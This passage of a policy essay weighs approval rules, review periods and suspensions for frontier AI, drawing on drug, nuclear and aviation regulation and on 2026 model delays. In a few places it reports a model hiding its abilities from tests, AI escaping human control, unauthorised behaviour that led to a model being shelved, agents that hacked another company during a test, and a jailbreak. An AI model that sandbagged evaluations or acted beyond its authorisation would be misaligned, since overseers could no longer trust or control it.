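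But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, even a company that did only safety research would need more than 30 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. Near the limit of what is feasible, Gan's preferred policy has the company do safety research first and then resume development. This leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

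Gan points out that if safety research goes badly, a fixed limit on risk means a longer delay, and a fixed deadline means more risk. Advocates of limits often avoid this choice. His figures are only as reliable as the judgements they are based on, and he doesn't consider how the rival would react.

### Banning superintelligence

The strictest limit is a ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation (Common Dreams, 2026).

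The best argument for a ban is that approving models case by case requires knowledge nobody has. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that this approach is bound to fail because scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine what a future model might do. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A regulator can withdraw a bad drug after approving it, but may not be able to withdraw an AI system that has escaped human control. The developers' own figures also support a ban. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent, far above the risk that any regulator discussed in this section would accept.

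In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He accepts that the risk can never be zero but thinks the right choices can make it very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

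Mowshowitz is right that the belief that AI can be built safely is the weak point. If the risk of losing control stayed near 25 per cent, the benefits would not justify it under any of the rules above except an expected-value test with enormous benefits and a low value on lives. The argument about rivals is stronger. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders halted. On that estimate, an American ban would gain about a year unless other countries joined it, so the case for a permanent ban depends on an international agreement and a way to verify compliance.

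A ban would also require testing, because officials would have to decide when a system surpasses human abilities. Fist and colleagues say that AI is already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. A law covering any system that is better than humans at even one task would ban products already on sale. A law covering only systems that are better at everything might apply only after the danger had arrived.

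OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and make the first threshold depend on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. It gives no number for the threshold and does not say how large a chance of losing control it would accept.

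## Deciding how much proof to demand

A regulator has to apply any approval rule to imperfect evidence, so it will sometimes approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Either mistake can lead to deaths as well as financial losses, since blocking a safe model may delay a drug it would have helped to find. Demanding more proof reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, so the regulator has to decide how much proof to require.

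### The break-even probability

Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous, and the regulator must approve it or block it. Blocking a safe model loses its benefits, B. Approving a dangerous one causes a loss, L. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, approval has an expected loss of p × L and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. Approval is the better choice when

p × L < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B ÷ (B + L).

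The invented release had a benefit of $20 billion, and a million deaths at $13 million each came to $13 trillion. Leave out its other risks, and call a model dangerous if releasing it would lead to the million deaths. The limit is then

$20 billion ÷ ($20 billion + $13,000 billion) ≈ 0.15 per cent,

or about 1 in 650. The invented release had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing those deaths, so it passes, as it did under the expected-value test. This is the same test, written as a limit on a probability.

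For a product that could bring $20 million in benefits or do $5 million of damage, the limit is 80 per cent, so a regulator should approve it unless the evidence against it is strong. If the limit is 0.15 per cent, the developer has to supply strong evidence of safety. Under this rule, who should bear the burden of proof depends on the sizes of B and L, although people often argue about it as a matter of principle.

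L and B both depend on the circumstances. If a dangerous model would cause the disaster only one time in ten, L falls to $1.3 trillion and the limit rises to about 1.5 per cent. If instead blocking a model only postpones it for three months while the developer removes the danger, B falls to $5 billion and the limit to about 0.04 per cent. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for more proof when a refusal is temporary.

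### What a test can change

Suppose that 1 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous. With no other information, a regulator should block them all, since 1 per cent is well above the 0.15 per cent threshold. Now suppose evaluators have a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If they tested 10,000 models, they would flag 90 dangerous models and 990 safe ones, and pass 10 dangerous models and 8,910 safe ones.

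| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Clean | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

A clean result brings the probability of danger below the limit, so the regulator should approve the model. A flag raises that probability to about 8 per cent, so the regulator should block the model. About 92 per cent of blocked models are safe, so most developers who complained about a refusal would be right that their own model was safe. Blocking is still justified because approving one dangerous model does as much damage as blocking 650 safe ones, and the flagged group contains only about 11 safe models for every dangerous one.

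The evaluators could also set a stricter pass mark. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of dangerous models but flags 40 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models approved | Share of blocked models that are safe | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 0 | 100 | None blocked | $130bn |
| Block all | 9,900 | 0 | 99% | $19.8bn |
| Original test | 990 | 10 | 92% | $15.0bn |
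| Stricter pass mark | 3,960 | 1 | 98% | $9.2bn |

The stricter pass mark blocks four times as many safe models and still produces the smallest loss. A high share of safe models among those blocked therefore doesn't prove that a regulator was too cautious. To prove that, a critic would have to show that fewer than 1 in 650 of the models that only just failed were dangerous, which is hard because nobody finds out how a blocked model would have behaved.

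The test is useful only if between about 0.017 per cent (1 in 5,800) and 1.4 per cent of models are dangerous. Below that range, the regulator should approve even a flagged model, and above it, the regulator should block even a model with a clean result. If the original test caught 80 per cent of dangerous models instead of 90, a clean result would leave a 0.22 per cent chance of danger and the regulator would again have to block everything. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities lowers the catch rate in this way.

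The share of dangerous models among those submitted for approval may also depend on how strict the test is. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses this problem for drugs, where a company pays for a clinical trial and earns a reward if the regulator approves the drug. Suppose the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If a useless drug has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, the company makes money on average by putting useless drugs through trials, and most approved drugs could be useless. The paper recommends setting a useless drug's chance of passing at roughly a quarter of the ratio of cost to reward, or 1.25 per cent here.

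An AI developer has already paid for its model by the time it applies for approval, so applying again may cost it very little. A dangerous model with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time would have a 52 per cent chance of passing at least once in seven independent attempts. A regulator would therefore need to count earlier failures against a resubmitted model.

### How strict drug approval should be

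The FDA compares a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment and asks how likely the result would be if the drug did nothing. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out that drug regulators took this convention from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product matters much less than denying a dying patient a drug that works.

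They replaced it with a calculation of expected harm. They took the harm from approving a useless drug to be its side effects, which they set at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 1 is death, using national figures on injuries from medical treatment. They took the harm from rejecting an effective drug to be the severity of the disease it would have treated, estimated from deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also counted the harm to patients who wait while a trial recruits more people. Assuming that half of all drugs tested work, they found the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

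For pancreatic cancer, the best trial would have a 27.9 per cent chance of passing a useless drug, about 11 times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer, the chance would be 1.2 per cent, stricter than the convention. Of the 25 deadly diseases studied, the convention was too strict for 20 and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The journal version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

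This is good evidence that the FDA's convention is too strict for people with untreatable diseases. The exact figures are less certain, because the calculation assumes that all ineffective drugs have the same side effects and that a drug for any disease has a 50% chance of working.

The argument does not carry over to catastrophic AI risk, as the same method shows. With those severity scores, the break-even rule tells a regulator to approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless it is more than 91 per cent likely to be useless. For a prostate cancer drug the limit is about 42 per cent, and for the invented AI release it was a 0.15 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. Rejecting a good pancreatic cancer drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while approving the dangerous AI model is 650 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The people who bear a drug's side effects also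 hoped to gain from it, which is not true of most victims of a pandemic.

### Blame and drug delay

Even a regulator that has set the right standard of proof might not apply it, because officials have careers to protect. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, argues that officials face very different consequences for approving a harmful drug and for delaying a useful one. If a child dies from a drug's side effects, reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings, but parents whose child dies because the FDA has not yet approved a drug have probably never heard of it.

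The essay quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend approving genetically engineered insulin four months after receiving the application, at a time when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the caution delayed it by only about a month.

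Officials also face pressure to approve products quickly. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting the public. Waiting brings more information, but it becomes politically harder when companies and organised patients, such as people with AIDS, are demanding a product. The model also predicts that regulators will approve large, familiar companies' products sooner, even when those companies have worse safety records than average, because officials are less uncertain about them. An AI regulator could favour the biggest laboratories in this way without any corruption.

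The asymmetry of blame is probably weaker for AI than for drugs. The developer of a blocked frontier model is rich, well connected and knows exactly what it has lost, and customers are often waiting for the release. The critics' essay argues that false rejections deserve more attention because nothing corrects them, whereas a bad drug draws complaints and is then withdrawn. For AI, this argument favours caution about catastrophes, since nobody can withdraw a pandemic or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

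There is better evidence that drug reviews were slow. In 1980, *FDA Drug Approval*, by Congress's audit office (GAO), reported that approval took 20 months on average, 17 of them at the FDA, and that some important drugs reached patients abroad sooner. By 1991 the average was 33 months. It had fallen to 19 by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A 1992 law had let the FDA collect fees from companies and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Drugs still needed approval throughout, so much of the delay must have come from staffing and management.

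The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found a similar gap inside the agency when it compared 12 review divisions that work under the same law, using nearly 200 products launched from 2004 to 2012. It reports that the cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about twice as fast as average and three times as fast as the slowest division, without more resources, easier tasks or any loss of safety. Carpenter's model would predict this, since these fields also have the best-organised patients.

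Gathering the required evidence probably takes longer than reviewing it. Carpenter and Ezell observe in a 2024 paper on AI regulation that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments done before the decision. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that this slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, leaving patients worse off overall, as *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* recounts. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had no such law, so the 1962 law can explain only part of the decline.

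*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates the years of life lost while patients wait for new cancer drugs. For 27 trials in which a cancer drug lengthened patients' lives, it multiplied the gain in survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. Every year cut from the path between discovery and approval would have saved a median of 79,920 years of life per drug. That path takes 6 to 12 years, while the FDA's target for reviewing a priority drug is six months, so abolishing the review would save only a small part of that time. The sample also includes only drugs that worked, so the estimate leaves out patients who would have taken useless or harmful drugs if companies had skipped the trials.

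Faster decisions can lead to more false approvals. *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) describes how Carpenter and two colleagues used approval times for drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to study the effect of the FDA's deadlines. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals cluster just before deadlines and that those drugs have more safety problems afterwards. Doubtful drugs may take longer to review, which would explain some of the gap, but the deadlines still seem to have led officials to approve drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

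One false approval can also outweigh years of gains. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had been worth $14 billion to $31 billion between 1998 and 2005. Using reports that patients and doctors had chosen to send to the FDA, they attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. An estimate from a health insurer's records implies between 39,000 and 62,000 deaths, and a cost of $32 billion to $232 billion. An FDA official dismissed the higher figures as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. But if the higher figures are roughly right, the harm from this one drug cancelled out the whole benefit of faster reviews.

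### Reactors and aircraft

American nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulators have stifled. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a study of plants built between 1976 and 1988, which found that indirect costs, such as pay for engineers and managers, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise in costs. The institute blames growing regulation for making plants increasingly burdensome to build.

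The same MIT researchers, however, concluded from 50 years of construction data that changes in safety rules were only one of many causes of cost overruns, MIT News reported. They also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although builders normally expect repetition to save money. Tightening rules or badly run building sites could have caused this. Either would also raise spending on engineers and managers, so the 72 per cent figure does not show how much of the rise regulators caused.

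Recent licensing decisions make it a little easier to tell the effect of the rules from that of other causes. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, two years after the company applied. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) reports that the technical review took under 18 months, nine months less than the agency had estimated. The NRC (2026) then took 14 months to review a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee.

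The NRC reviewed TerraPower's application under its old construction rules, because the regulations meant to speed up permitting had not yet taken effect. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) gives several reasons the review was fast. TerraPower had met with the agency for years before filing, its 14,000-page application needed no revision, and its design separates the reactor from the generating equipment, so reviewers had less to examine. Congress and the White House had also been pressing for faster permits, so the old rules might not produce the same result under a government less interested in speed.

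TerraPower expects to finish building in February 2031, almost five years after getting the permit, and will then need a separate operating licence. The construction review therefore took about two of the expected seven years from application to finished plant. Regulation also accounts for some of the years of preparation before the application, but any careful builder would do part of that engineering anyway.

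Castro says in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Much of this time overlaps with design and flight testing that a manufacturer would have to do anyway, so the approval rule adds less delay than that. A long review doesn't guarantee safety. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, about five years after the company applied. Two of the aircraft crashed within the next two years, killing 346 people, and investigators criticised the agency for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing.

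Approval causes some delay in all three industries, but the length depends heavily on staffing, the quality of applications and how early companies and officials start talking. An AI regulator with few experts would probably be slow under any statute.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. Companies test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods, because they need its permission. They also have a reason to behave well after a product is approved, since most of their future profits depend on getting the next one approved. This incentive should work for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

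The system suits drugs because a drug is a fixed molecule with a known sponsor. Researchers know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can give the drug to enough people to estimate how common they are. Trials are hard to hide, and so are sales, because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI does not yet meet most of these conditions.

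After a model is approved, its developer or a customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs a new decision. These changes also make evidence harder to pool. Doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but two companies using the same AI model may have given it different abilities and safeguards. The company that deploys a model may also know much less about it than the company that trained it, and there is no equivalent of doctors and pharmacists to control who uses it.

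A rejected drug is usually harmless in storage, but someone could steal a rejected model and use it. A veto over release would come too late to prevent that, so the regulator might have to require prior approval for large training runs, or for the data centres that host them.

The harms are also harder to list. Carpenter and Ezell compare attacks by expert testers with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a fall in house prices as bad as the one that happened. They also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the most restrictive rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

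Inspection would need many more people. American government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even drug regulators struggle to make companies finish testing after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

Carpenter and Ezell judge that the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. This lack means that regulators do not know the test's catch rate, which the break-even rule depends on. If the test is weak, the decision depends on how likely the regulator thought a catastrophe was beforehand. A regulator who started with an estimate of 1 per cent would block nearly everything, while one who started at 1 in 10,000 would approve nearly everything,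 and neither could show that the other was wrong.

Approval rules for frontier AI may be workable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to notice an undeclared project, and the expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Regulators can also start with lighter rules and learn from them. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. It required review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Over those decades, researchers developed the clinical trials and statistics that made the later rules workable. The FDA now often accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of proof of longer survival. A capability threshold for AI would similarly let regulators act on a measurable warning sign instead of waiting for harm.

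European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States but later moved towards the American standard, so international competition does not always lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell recognise, however, that learning step by step may be a poor way to handle the worst risks, because a severe enough disaster could be hard to recover from. It worked for drugs partly because each disaster was small enough for the country to survive and pass a better law. This seems the strongest reason to set up an approval regime's testing early, even if the power to refuse approval comes later.

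### The case against any pre-approval

Daniel Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes requiring any permission before release. He accepts that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, but argues that a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a drug, and that American law has long preferred punishing harmful speech afterwards to licensing speech in advance. The comparison is reasonable for a model that answers questions, but weaker for one that can break into a computer network by itself.

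Castro also argues that review would be too slow for products developed in months. This is a serious objection, since a three-month wait for the hypothetical release would cost about $5 billion. But the NRC's recent reviews and the differences between FDA divisions suggest that the FAA's five to nine years is a poor guide to how long an AI review would take.

His warning about politics is harder to answer. He points to the dispute between Anthropic and what is now called the Department of War, and asks what would have happened if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. Companies would then compete for officials' favour as well as for customers. An approval law with vague criteria would increase this danger. But the suspensions and delays of summer 2026 happened without such a law, so not having one offers limited protection. A statute with published criteria,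 a deadline and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the current arrangement.

Castro adds that other countries will keep releasing models, including ones that anyone can download, so American rules would burden American companies without stopping attackers. This argument reduces L in the break-even rule. If there is a 50 per cent chance that attackers could do the same damage with another model, blocking this one prevents only half the expected loss, and the limit rises from 0.15 to about 0.3 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the limit rises to about 1.5 per cent. At that limit, the regulator should approve an untested model with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous but block one that the test has flagged, which has an 8 per cent chance. The argument therefore justifies a looser standard, but it would justify having no standard only if attackers were almost certain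 to find a substitute.

Castro's alternative to pre-approval is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money for voluntary testing, develop safeguards for specific risks, and fix the insecure software that attackers already exploit. These are good ideas whether or not there is a veto. But better software would do nothing against a biological attack, and voluntary testing doesn't settle what happens if a developer disagrees with a bad result. Castro says the more important question is what the government does after it gains access.

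Relying on the law to punish harm afterwards leaves the problem of the judgment-proof company, and the break-even rule shows how much that matters. Suppose the developer of the invented release is worth $1 trillion, against a possible loss of $13 trillion, and would keep $10 billion of the $20 billion benefit. Its own break-even probability is

$10 billion ÷ ($10 billion + $1,000 billion) ≈ 1 per cent,

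more than six times the limit for society as a whole. If the chance of danger were 0.5 per cent, the company would expect to lose $5 billion and gain almost $10 billion, so releasing the model would be profitable. Society would expect to lose $65 billion and gain about $20 billion.

This calculation overstates how well liability deters in one respect, because it assumes that the victims would win. They might struggle to prove that a terrorist succeeded because of one particular model. It also leaves out that most executives would want to avoid killing a million people whatever a court could take from them. But the executives most likely to release a dangerous model are the ones who sincerely believe it is safe, and the prospect of a lawsuit will do little to correct that belief.

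Lawmakers could extend liability by requiring developers to buy insurance, but no insurer could pay $13 trillion either. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running a risk too large to insure. This would make companies pay for the risk while they still could. The proposal works only if a smaller accident happens first, which is plausible for hacking but much less so for an engineered pandemic.

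A regulator could still let the courts handle smaller harms, such as the hypothetical release's $5 billion cyber incident, and use its veto only for harms that no developer could pay for.

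## Review periods, staged release and emergency suspension

A regulator with a veto has options short of permanent refusal. It can ask for more time, require the developer to fix a particular fault, or require a staged release, in which a few vetted users get the model first and access widens as evidence comes in. It can also allow a full release and keep the power to stop it later. Most of the disputes of 2026 were about these options.

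Staged release and emergency suspension depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and the developer loses that control once people have downloaded the model. A regulator therefore has more reason to require a review before an open release than before one the company can reverse.

### What a month of waiting is worth

A review before release pays for itself if the harm it prevents is worth more than the benefits it postpones:

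c × p × L > B × t ÷ 365

Here p is the chance of a disaster, L is its cost, and c is the share of such dangers that the review finds and the developer removes. B is the model's yearly benefit and t is the length of the review in days.

The invented release brings $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so a 30-day review costs $1.6 billion. The million deaths were valued at $13 trillion. If the review catches half of the dangers, it pays only when

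p > $1.6 billion ÷ (0.5 × $13,000 billion) ≈ 1 in 4,000.

The hypothetical release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing those deaths. The review would prevent $0.65 billion of expected harm but still leave society about $1 billion worse off. The review becomes worthwhile if we also count the one-in-a-million chance of extinction, because halving that risk is worth $52 billion at the same value per life.

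Longer reviews find more dangers, but each extra month probably finds fewer than the one before. In the table, each 30 days of testing is assumed to find half of the remaining dangers.

| Length of review | Benefits postponed | Net gain if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 | Net gain if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1.6bn | +$4.9bn | −$1.0bn |
| 60 days | $3.3bn | +$6.5bn | −$2.3bn |
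| 90 days | $4.9bn | +$6.4bn | −$3.8bn |
| 180 days | $9.9bn | +$2.9bn | −$8.6bn |

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the June 2026 executive order's cut in the review period from 90 to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the 90-day period would be worth $1.6 billion more than the 30-day one, but if it is 1 in 10,000, both are too long.

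Giving vetted users access to the model during the review reduces the loss. For the hypothetical release, the review is worthwhile if these users account for at least 60 per cent of the model's benefits. If they account for three-quarters, the month-long review costs $0.4 billion and is worthwhile at any chance of disaster above about 1 in 16,000. Such a high share is plausible for a model whose main value is finding software flaws, because a fairly small number of companies maintain the software that everyone else uses. It is much less plausible for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

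Vetted users also provide evidence about a model's safety, because they can find holes in its safeguards and will notice if it behaves strangely at work. But banks and hospitals do not try to make pathogens, so an uneventful trial with 200 of them is weak evidence of what criminals would do.

The head start directly lowers the risk from hacking, since defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same help. It gives no equivalent protection against a new pathogen, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days.

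Suspending models after release costs less on average than making every release wait, because only the suspended models lose time. If a regulator wrongly suspended one release in ten for 18 days, the length of a federal suspension in June 2026, the average cost for releases like the hypothetical one would be about $0.1 billion each. If every release had to wait a month, it would be $1.6 billion. This comparison slightly understates the cost of suspension, because a customer who has built a business on a model loses more when it is suspended than when it arrives late.

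A bigger limitation is that suspension prevents only harms that give some warning. A gang running thousands of attacks through a model leaves traces in the developer's logs, but suspension won't stop an attacker who already has a workable plan for a pathogen, because they no longer need the model.

### Five delays in 2026

No statute required any of the main delays to frontier models in 2026. Companies chose three of them, the government ordered one, and OpenAI accepted another at the government's request.

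| What was delayed | Who decided | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | Its hacking ability made it too dangerous | February to June |
| Use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | National security, without details | 18 days |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Security concerns | Unclear |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Shelved for good; a successor followed within weeks |
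| Training of the next Claude | Anthropic | Security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, found high-severity flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In April the company gave the model to about 50 organisations, including security firms, large technology companies and the US government, so that they could start fixing the flaws. It expanded access to about 200 organisations on 2 June and soon afterwards released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public.

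Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes the remark. The break-ins that the early repairs prevented would be much harder to count. Even so, this is the best case for staged release from 2026, because the organisations that got the model first could use it to protect everybody else.

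The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was far more abrupt. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could no longer use either model without a licence. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were citizens, so it switched both models off for all customers.

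Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on exporting civilian technology that foreign intelligence services could use, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

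The government's reasons came out mostly through the press. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relayed reports that Amazon had shown officials a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and that the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, citing "significant progress" on the risks.

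He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments that, according to DW, included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

Losing 18 days of the invented release would cost about $1 billion. The actual cost of the suspension is unknown, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, alleging that the loss of access had significantly harmed its business. The suspension also had a lasting effect on Fable 5, which returned with guardrails that limit its abilities and hand requests to weaker models more often, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

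Anthropic also gave the government a preview of Fable 5 before its release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, Mondaq reports, but the suspension came within days of the launch. Either the preview did not reveal the jailbreak or officials changed their minds about how much it mattered. A formal approval would at least have left a record of which happened.

Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and the company began with a small group of approved organisations while officials evaluated security concerns. Less is known about this case than about the others. The government had already shown that it could take a model offline in an evening, so OpenAI had good reason to agree whatever it thought of the concerns.

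On 28 September, OpenAI chose to abandon the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited weeks for a replacement. The case shows that a developer's internal criteria can stop the release of a finished product, although OpenAI wrote those criteria and could have changed them.

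Anthropic's latest delay affects a model it has not yet begun to train. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and has built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal.

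If the next Claude were worth as much as the hypothetical release and came out six weeks late, the delay would cost about $2.3 billion. The blog Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could confirm a delay, since only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough. It accepts that there was some delay, because the prospectus for the company's share sale had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost little.

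Anthropic's own delay of Mythos was the longest of the five delays to a finished model, lasting about seven times as long as the government's suspension of Mythos's successors. These cases don't support the criticism that approval rules cause delay, because there were no such rules and companies with a great deal of money at stake still decided to wait. But the companies could plan around their own delays, whereas the government's suspension came without warning or stated criteria and, in the case of Fable 5, affected people who were already using the product.

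### What became of the voluntary framework

Officials met the June order's deadline for a review framework and took companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia through it at the White House on 4 August. Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document. The companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

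People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. One person described the definition as officials telling the industry "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

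Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that earlier proposals often ignored what companies do with their unreleased models. The rule on employee access therefore seems the most useful part of the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model took part when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July, and a review covering only customer access would not have addressed this.

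Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This avoids testing an early version that later training makes more dangerous, but most of the 30-day review then delays the release. If the government began testing an early version while the developer was still running its own tests, it could use the last week or so to check for changes.

The framework excludes open models, which is backwards if the aim is to prevent irreversible harm. The exclusion has a practical reason, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Some American developers of open models also dislike the exclusion. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

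OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review around the start of September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, so outsiders cannot count the reviews, measure how long they take or check whether they find anything.

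The administration has given a few reasons for the secrecy and for keeping the review voluntary. The June order classifies the benchmark that measures hacking ability, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that publishing a detailed one could show attackers how to improve their own systems. The order doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official defended keeping it private, telling Axios in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On keeping the review voluntary, Trump had said he did not want the government to slow down innovation.

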